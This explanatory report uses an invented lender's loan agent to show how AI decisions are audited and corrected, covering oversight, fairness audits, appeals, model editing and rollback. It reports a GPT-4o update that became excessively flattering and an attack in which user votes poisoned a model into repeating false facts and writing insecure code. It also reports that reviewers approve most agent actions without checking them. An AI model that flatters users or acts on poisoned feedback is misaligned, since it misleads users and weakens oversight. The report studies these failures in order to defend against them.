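About 21 of every 22 alarms are false, although the alarm seems accurate. If one decision in ten were bad, 84% of the alarms would be correct. A vendor's test on files with many planted errors therefore doesn't show what share of alarms will be correct in ordinary use.

The alarm is still useful because staff would find 95 of the 100 bad decisions by reading 2,093 files instead of 100,000. But people who keep clearing false alarms may stop reading the flagged files properly.

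### When a low override rate means inattentive reviewers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

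The AI was simulated, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong that often, so these figures don't predict errors in ordinary practice. The effect also varies between people and tasks. In an aircraft-identification experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases, while US Military Academy cadets did so in 3.9%.

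Reviewers who approve one action after another work more like Larkfield's staff. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used the study to justify replacing manual approval in its own product, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects.

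The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so people may pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to a stream of small ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching actions they saw in permission prompts. The rate was highest among people who had written their own permission rules, possibly because they assumed the rules had already stopped anything serious.

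An override rate therefore depends on the reviewers as well as the agent:

```
override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × w
```

Here *e* is the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch, and *w* is the share of right decisions they overturn. If *w* is zero, an override rate of 2% could come from an agent that is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers who catch every error, or from an agent that is wrong 20% of the time and reviewers who catch one error in ten.

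Larkfield can estimate *c* by planting files with known errors. If staff catch 10 of 50 planted errors, *c* is about 20%, and an override rate of 2% implies that about 10% of the reviewed decisions were wrong. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for describing what an agent may do and how well it stays within its limits. Under the standard, a claim about an agent's autonomy is treated as false if the approval logs show that reviewers accept its proposals reflexively. Firms would collect approval times, edit and rejection rates, checks on a sample of reviews, and results from planted wrong proposals. At Larkfield, an officer who typically approves a decline in eight seconds can't have compared two pay slips with the application.

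To improve review, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests having reviewers form their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements. Forming an independent judgement uses up much of the time the agent saves, so Larkfield might reserve that step for a random share of declines. The survey also warns against throughput measures that would harm reviewers' careers when they override the AI.

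### Comparing approval rates

Suppose Larkfield approves 360 of 500 men and 260 of 400 women in one week. The approval rates are 72% and 65%, a gap of 7 percentage points. Some gap would usually appear by chance, so the auditor needs a confidence interval:

```
standard error = √(0.72 × 0.28 / 500  +  0.65 × 0.35 / 400) = 0.031

95% interval   = 0.07 ± 1.96 × 0.031 = 0.009 to 0.131
```

The standard error is the typical amount by which chance alone would move the gap. The interval runs from about 1 to 13 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the gap's true size is very uncertain. With a quarter as many applicants and the same approval rates, the interval would run from −5 to 19 points, and the auditor couldn't rule out equal treatment. An auditor who makes twenty such comparisons should expect about one to look significant by chance.

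The gap is a reason to compare similar applicants, or to resubmit files with only the sex changed. It doesn't prove discrimination, because the men and women may have had different incomes and debts.

American employers more often use a ratio. Here the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.65 / 0.72, or 0.90. Under the "four-fifths rule", which US officials call only a rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem. Larkfield would pass, even though the gap is probably real.

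Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 bias audits they could find under New York's hiring law. Most reported no ratios below 0.8, but many of the tools could have fallen below that level when the researchers accounted for applicants whose sex or race was missing. Suppose another 100 Larkfield applicants left the question about sex blank, and Larkfield approved 60 of them. If all 60 were men and the 40 it declined were women, the approval rates would be 75% for men and 59% for women, and the ratio would fall to 0.79. That is the worst case, but an audit that leaves out those 100 people would not show this possibility.

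For tools that give scores, the New York law requires comparing the share of each group that scores above the median. But an employer may use a quite different cut-off to decide who gets an interview, and two groups with equal shares above the median can have very different shares above that cut-off.

Lenders in the United States have lost one legal reason to measure such gaps. Regulation B stopped covering disparate impact (harm to a group from a practice that appears neutral) on 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not accept the change. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) notes that lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws.

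### Correct figures that mislead

A company can mislead an auditor without falsifying any records by choosing which ones the auditor sees. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this on seven datasets. In one about incomes, the true ratio between groups was 0.67. A sample of a tenth of the data could have a ratio as high as 0.95 without any of the seven statistical tests detecting that it was unrepresentative. With a fifth of the data, the highest undetected ratio was 0.84, which still passes the four-fifths rule. On some other datasets, selective sampling could barely improve the ratio without being detected.

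These results assume that the company knows which tests it will face and that someone can compare the sample with the full data, which many auditors can't do. Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors to use a large sample that the company didn't choose and to keep the right to consult all the data.

A company can also pass an audit and then change its model. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) shows that no finite audit removes this possibility, although more audit data and stricter tolerances reduce it. A method in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) can make it easier to detect when a company falsifies its answers during the audit. The company has to answer a large set of cases without knowing which ones the auditor will use, so it must falsify many more answers to hide a bias.

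A metric's definition is easier to change than its sample. Suppose 25 of Larkfield's 62 overrides were of a kind that its managers decide to count as "returned for documents" from April. The override rate would fall from 20% to 12% in the next quarter even if performance stayed the same. Larkfield should return every metric with its raw counts and a number identifying the definition used, and should keep old reports. Gerchick and colleagues found employers and auditors posting new audits at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier figures.

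Classifying reviewers' changes in more detail can be useful if Larkfield does it consistently. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) records whether a reviewer kept the agent's decision and only improved the explanation, or replaced the decision. Frequent rewording may point to a poor letter template, while frequent reversals under one policy clause suggest that the clause is unclear or the agent lacks information. CHAP also lets an organisation break these figures down by model version and reviewer role.

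Versions matter because an average can hide a bad update. Here is a possible reply for a different sample of 300 files:

```
GET /metrics/error_rate?product=personal_loan&by=agent_version

{ "definition": "error_rate-3",
  "sample": "random, drawn by outside_auditor_02",
  "results": [
    {"agent_version": "4.1", "checked": 200, "wrong": 2},
    {"agent_version": "4.2", "checked": 100, "wrong": 7} ] }
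```

The combined error rate is 3%, but it is 1% for version 4.1 and 7% for version 4.2, which handled Byrne's application. A combined rate can also fall while the rate for every type of application rises. If half of all applications are simple, with 1% errors, and half are complicated, with 9%, the average is 5%. If the rates rise to 2% and 10% but four-fifths of applications are now simple, the average falls to 3.6%.

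A metric may stop measuring what it used to once managers have to meet a target for it. Rao and colleagues list this problem, known as Goodhart's law, among the obstacles to monitoring. If Larkfield rewarded a low override rate, staff could meet the target by overriding less or by reviewing only easy files. A five-day target for corrections would give them a reason to close a difficult complaint and reopen it under a new number. An auditor can make this harder by checking a random sample of files that staff approved or closed, without announcing the selection in advance.

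### Protecting people in small counts

Detailed breakdowns help an auditor find faults, but they can also reveal decisions about individuals. If Byrne is the only applicant on her street with two employers and the interface reports one decline in that group, a neighbour who knows about her café job can work out that Larkfield turned her down.

Random noise gives stronger protection than a minimum group size, because it also blurs the difference between two large totals. In a method called differential privacy, the interface adds a small random number to each count before returning it:

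```
reported count = true count + noise,   average size of noise = 1 / ε
```

The setting ε (epsilon) controls the trade-off, and a smaller value means more noise. At 0.5, the noise shifts a count by an average of 2, up or down. Counts of 12 and 11 declines, which would have revealed Byrne's result, might come back as 10 and 13. Including or leaving out her decision would change the probability of any reply by a factor of at most about 1.65.

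That protection weakens with each query. Someone who asked the same question 100 times and got fresh noise each time could average out most of the noise, so the interface should return the same answer to a repeated question and limit the total number of questions.

The noise makes almost no difference to a total of 3,472 declines. In a group of 20 applicants, though, an error of 2 in the count changes the decline rate by 10 percentage points, which could hide a serious disparity or create a false one. Noise therefore reduces precision most for small minorities, whose treatment is already hard to measure. Larkfield could add noise to the figures it publishes and give its outside auditor the exact counts under a duty of confidentiality.

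## How corrections are submitted and what they change

The complaints officer's correction to Nora Byrne's income figure went into a queue for review. The officer is allowed to request changes to that figure and to the loan decision, but not to the agent itself.

### Five kinds of correction

| Correction | Who may submit it | What it alters | How soon | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse one decision | The applicant or a complaints officer, with approval from lending staff | One outcome | Days | Make a new decision, if the loan hasn't been paid out |
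| Fix input data | The applicant or a complaints officer, with approval from lending staff | One field in one file | Minutes after approval | Restore the old value from the record |
| Label an error for later training | Staff who review files or, on a public chatbot, any user | Nothing at first, then perhaps a later version of the model | Weeks or months, if ever | Delete the label before training, or go back to an older model afterwards |
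| Change a prompt, rule or threshold | Engineers and the managers who own the lending policy | Every later decision | Minutes, or days with proper tests | Restore the old version and recheck the decisions made in between |
| Change the model's weights | The supplier, or whoever runs an open-weight model | Every later output, even on unrelated subjects | Minutes for a small edit, weeks for a training run | Restore a saved copy of the old weights |

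Reversing Byrne's refusal would not change how the agent decides later cases. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, so the agent could make the same mistake again. Labels change its behaviour only if somebody trains a model on them. Larkfield rents its model, so its labels may sit in a database that the supplier never uses.

A new instruction takes effect much faster. If Larkfield adds "Count the income on every pay slip" to the prompt, the agent reads that sentence with the next application. Larkfield could also rewrite passage 12 of the lending guide, which tells the agent to leave out casual earnings. Either change affects every applicant, so a complaints officer shouldn't be able to make it alone.

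### Byrne's correction from start to finish

The history of the correction might look like this:

```
GET /corrections/C-911/history

submitted      14 Sep   complaints_officer_07
authenticated  14 Sep   pay_slip_2 matches its hash from March
reviewed       17 Sep   lending_manager_03: permanent job, count it
tested         17 Sep   debt ratio 37.9%, default risk 14%, both pass
applied        18 Sep   new decision 74466: approved
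propagated      2 Oct   410 files checked, 44 refusals reversed
closed          5 Oct   decision 48213 unchanged
```

The interface authenticates both the person and the evidence. It confirms that officer 07 is handling Byrne's complaint, then compares the pay slip with the hash that Larkfield stored in March. If Byrne had first sent the slip in September, it would not match any stored hash. Larkfield could still accept the slip, but its March refusal would have been correct given the information it had then.

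A different employee, the lending manager, reviews the correction and decides whether the café job counts as casual work. The manager should write down the reason, because the same question will come up in other files.

Software then reruns both lending rules with an income of €3,400, because changing the income affects the default risk as well as the debt ratio. Larkfield should use the March policy to decide whether the refusal was wrong. Before lending, it also needs a fresh credit report, because Byrne may have taken on other debts since March.

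"Reviewed" and "applied" need separate entries because a manager can approve a correction that never reaches the lending system. The correction counts as applied only when the new decision exists and Larkfield has sent Byrne a letter about it.

To find similar cases, Larkfield searches for every refusal under the same prompt version in which the applicant sent at least two pay slips. Suppose there are 410. Software adds up the slips and finds 140 files in which the agent used less than the total. With the full income, 52 of those applicants would have passed both rules. Staff read the 52 files, find that eight of the second jobs really were casual, and reverse the other 44 refusals. The search isn't limited to the quarter in which Byrne applied, because the fault may have begun earlier.

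Closing the correction leaves the March record unchanged, including the wrong income of €3,000. A new entry holds the right figure and points to the old one. When someone requests decision 48213, the interface can show both entries and mark the first as superseded. If Larkfield overwrote the wrong figure, the hash check would fail, and an auditor could no longer see what the agent had done.

### How often appeals succeed

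Large-scale figures on appeals exist for both social media and American health insurance, but the published totals don't separate decisions by software from decisions by people.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). A report by HateAid, a German group that supports targets of online abuse, found lower success rates for internal complaints. The MEP Arimont (2026) cited the report in a question to the Commission, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. It found that 24% of complaints succeeded in 2024 but only 7.2% in 2025. Platforms may have made fewer mistakes or become less willing to admit them.

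Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026. Where its staff could review the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. In 7,378 cases, mostly about suspended accounts, the platform sent nothing to review and the user won by default, which brought users' overall win rate to 88%. Decisions took 65 days on average. Platforms don't have to follow them, so a user who wins can remain suspended, and the centre still gets no consistent data on whether platforms comply.

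In the United States, many health insurers require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before paying for it. Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run mainly for people over 65, fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

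The figures are even more lopsided for stays in skilled nursing facilities, which look after people recovering from illness or surgery. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, found that the insurers denied 12% of requests, patients appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. According to the American Hospital Association's summary of a companion report, the insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for rehabilitation facilities.

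| Type of decision | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| EU platform moderation, internal complaints | Not given | 30% |
| EU platform moderation, Appeals Centre Europe | Not given | 59% after review, 88% with defaults |
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

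The nursing-facility figures don't show that 95% of the denials were wrong, because nobody rechecked the 82% that patients didn't appeal. Suppose every reversal fixed a real mistake and every denial that survived an appeal was right. The share of all denials that were wrong could then lie anywhere between two limits:

```
no unappealed denial was wrong:     18% × 95%        = 17.1%
every unappealed denial was wrong:  18% × 95% + 82%  = 99.1%
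```

The inspector general concludes only that insurers initially denied some patients necessary care and that the denials nobody appealed are a concern.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. But people also fail to appeal because they are ill, don't know they can, or received a letter that hid the mistake. *Conceptualising Contestability* raised the danger that a lender could write its explanations to discourage challenges. Such a lender would have few appeals and might appear to make few errors.

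A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. Reversal rates also depend on the reviewers' incentives. Among the largest insurers in 2025, the average reversal rate was 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and the inspector general has suggested that this makes insurers check more carefully. The other two markets have no automatic review, so their lower rates may partly reflect weaker checks.

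To estimate its error rate, Larkfield has to examine refusals that nobody contested. Suppose 40 of the 3,472 applicants it refused in the first quarter complained, and it reversed 30 of those refusals, or 75%. It then draws 200 of the other 3,432 files at random and finds that 10 of those refusals were wrong, or 5%. At that rate, about 172 of the 3,432 refusals were wrong. Adding the 30 reversals makes about 202, or 5.8% of all refusals. Because the sample is small, the true rate among people who didn't complain could plausibly be from 3% to 9%.

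Even this estimate leaves out loans that the agent should have refused. An applicant who gets one of those has no reason to complain.

### Models designed for correction

A reviewer can change some models' answers by correcting an intermediate step. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such models to grade arthritis from knee x-rays. The model works in two stages:

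```
concepts = g(x-ray)        e.g. bone spurs, narrowed joint space
grade    = f(concepts)
```

The second stage, *f*, doesn't receive the x-ray. If a radiologist changes the value for bone spurs, the software runs *f* again and the grade changes according to how much *f* depends on bone spurs. In simulated corrections, fixing two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a four-level scale from 0 to 3. The corrected values came from the dataset's labels, so the study doesn't show how well real doctors would do.

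The design works only if the final answer comes from the concepts alone. Koh and colleagues point out that some models list concepts as an extra output, and editing those concepts has no effect on the answer. If a model uses both the concepts and the original image, an edit may have some effect, but the image's influence on the answer can still offset it.

Larkfield could build its loan system so that the agent reads the documents and fills in a form with monthly income, monthly debts and employment type, and an ordinary program applies the lending rules to the form. Correcting the income to €3,400 would then be certain to change the debt ratio to 37.9%. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring What Matters* that a system is a concept bottleneck model if a language model answers fixed questions and a rule turns the answers into a decision.

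They tested these models on pictures of cartoon robots, where they knew the true rule for telling two types apart. With the right concepts, correcting every mistake raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, compared with 88% for a model that used no concepts. A simulated expert who was right 80% of the time raised accuracy to 88.6% by checking only one doubtful concept per robot. Checking them all raised it only to 86.0%, because the expert's mistakes replaced correct values. Larkfield's staff might likewise do better by checking the one field the agent was unsure of than by re-entering the whole form.

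Corrections sometimes made the models much worse. When another AI model had labelled the concepts in the training data, replacing all the predicted concepts with the true ones cut accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, little better than guessing between two types. The cause was leakage, in which the second stage learns to use extra information in the first stage's numbers. A value of 0.63 for "square head" might also contain information about the feet, which is lost when the value is corrected to exactly 1. Skirzyński and colleagues confirmed this by rounding the model's own answers to yes or no, which corrected nothing but reduced accuracy by a similar amount. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models trained to carry less of this extra information improved steadily as the researchers corrected more groups of concepts.

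The same problem could affect Larkfield's form. If the agent entered a lower income for applicants from certain addresses, the income field would carry information about the address. An officer could correct the figure for Byrne, but the form has no field for the address bias, so the officer couldn't correct the bias itself. In the robot test, the list of concepts left out some foot shapes. Even with every listed concept corrected, the standard model was right for 77% of robots with those feet and 92% of the rest.

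### Editing a language model's stated reasoning

The bottleneck can also be ordinary text. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a program classifies a picture from its written caption alone. Adding one phrase to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the types of image the program most often got wrong. The researchers took each phrase from the list for the correct answer, so the test shows that the text controls the answer, but not that users would know what to add.

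A language model's chain of thought looks similar, but the model can usually still see the whole file while it writes. Changing "use 3,000" to "use 3,400" in Byrne's stored trace would not by itself change the decision, which has already been made. If the supplier allowed it, the officer could give the edited trace back to the model and ask for a new decision. The edit would affect the new answer only if that answer depended on the edited step, and the causal tests described earlier found that this varies with the model and the task. Editing the reasoning summary is even less useful, because the agent never reads it.

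The officer should therefore correct the income in the data that the debt-ratio tool uses. An interface that lets people edit the reasoning field should tell them that they are only adding a comment. Otherwise, they may think they have fixed the decision.

### Editing the model's weights

Model editing changes a small part of a model's weights to replace one fact with another, without retraining the whole model. A typical edit might teach a model that the photographer Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola. Early papers reported success rates of about 96%.

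Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, showed that much of this success came from how researchers ran their tests. The test supplied the correct previous words as the model wrote its answer, so if the model wrote "Pablo", the test replaced it with "Horacio" and then gave credit for "Coppola". Many tests also cut the answer off at the right length, which hid any nonsense that followed. When edited models had to answer normally, six methods had an average success rate of 38.5% on questions that one model had previously got wrong. After 1,000 edits in a row, the average fell to about 10%.

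Edits can also damage unrelated abilities. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a geometric explanation. A model's internal numbers vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and what matters is the size of a change relative to that normal variation:

```
relative change = change caused by the edit / usual variation in that direction
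```

If the numbers usually vary by 0.001 in one direction, an edit that moves them by 0.01 is ten times the normal variation, though the same edit would be trivial in a direction where they vary more. Repeated edits can add up. The paper presents this as a hypothesis that further tests could disprove, and large distortions don't always make a model's answers worse.

In its experiments, a simpler method worked better. Software stored the new facts as text, looked up the relevant one for each question and added it to the prompt. On a reasoning model that had received many edits, this method produced the new answer 90% of the time, compared with 46% for the best method that changed the weights. Some edited reasoning models started with the new fact but returned to the old one as they reasoned. The lookup method makes each answer slower, but removing a mistaken correction only requires deleting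 a line of text.

Editing a model can make it worse at its job without lowering its scores on the usual tests. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to a model with 7 billion weights. With one gentle method, the model's score on a standard multiple-choice exam stayed at 62.75%. But its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% on questions about unedited facts, which it answered using a mixture of correct, outdated and deliberately misleading documents. The test was harsher than normal use because every question came with misleading documents, but the result should still worry a lender whose agent mostly reads documents.

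Anand tried five combinations of model and editing method. In three of them, the exam score fell to chance, although the edits still appeared completely successful.

Newer methods do less harm to general abilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, protect the directions that matter most to those abilities and report that the abilities largely survive up to 20,000 edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes separate memory entries for short phrases and keeps over 96% of the model's average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits. These results make collapse look avoidable, but a good general score doesn't rule out the subtler damage that Anand found.

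Larkfield has little need for model editing, because Byrne's income belongs in her file and the rule about second jobs belongs in the lending guide, where staff can read it and change it back.

### When feedback makes a model worse

Anyone who can submit corrections may be able to submit false ones. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user who could only write prompts and vote on the replies could change a model for everyone if its developer trained it on those votes. The altered models repeated invented facts and false financial news, and wrote less secure code. Their general abilities barely changed, so routine tests might not reveal the attack. The experiments used small models, and in the main experiments a tenth of the training examples were malicious, a far larger share than one customer could normally supply to a big company.

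Honest feedback can also do harm, as it did in the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the votes and other changes together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

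OpenAI's update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured flattery, and the company trusted the good results. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, when OpenAI said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the problem was clear, and engineers changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

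Larkfield's complaints could bias a model in a similar way. People complain about refusals but almost never about loans they shouldn't have got. In the example of 40 complaints, Larkfield would collect 30 "should have approved" labels and no "should have refused" labels. A model trained on them could learn to approve more people, including those who can't repay. Larkfield should therefore take training labels from the random sample too, and include approved loans that should have been refused.

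### Approval, tests and rollback

Suppose Larkfield decides to add the instruction about counting every pay slip. One person should write the change and another should approve it. The approver should preferably be someone responsible for lending policy who can judge whether the new rule is right, and needs to see test results as well as the wording.

Before release, Larkfield can run a regression test, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. It takes stored files for which staff have already established the right decision and runs each one many times, because the agent's answers vary. Here is an invented result, which counts a file as wrong if most of its runs were wrong:

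| Files | Wrong with the old prompt | Wrong with the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 40 with a permanent second job | 30 | 2 |
| 60 with casual extra earnings | 3 | 21 |
| 300 with one job | 6 | 6 |

The new prompt fixes Byrne's problem but also counts casual earnings that the policy excludes. A test limited to cases like hers would have missed this error. The wording "Count permanent part-time work, even if the hours vary" might do better, but Larkfield would have to test it on all 400 files again.

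A staged release uses the new version on a few applicants first, but it provides little evidence at a small lender. Larkfield handles about 138 applications a day, so a 5% trial covers about seven. After two weeks, there is still about a 5% chance that an error affecting 3% of applicants has not appeared. Larkfield could learn faster by running the new prompt on every application without acting on the result, then having staff examine the files where the two versions disagree. This uses more computing but puts no applicant at risk.

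Larkfield also has to keep the old prompt so that it can go back to it. Restoring it takes minutes but would bring back the fault that led to Byrne's refusal, so staff should decide every application with more than one pay slip until a better prompt is ready. A rollback also doesn't change decisions the agent has already made. Larkfield would have to use the prompt version in each decision record to find the applicants who got loans because of the faulty instruction, and it can't simply take back money it has already paid them.
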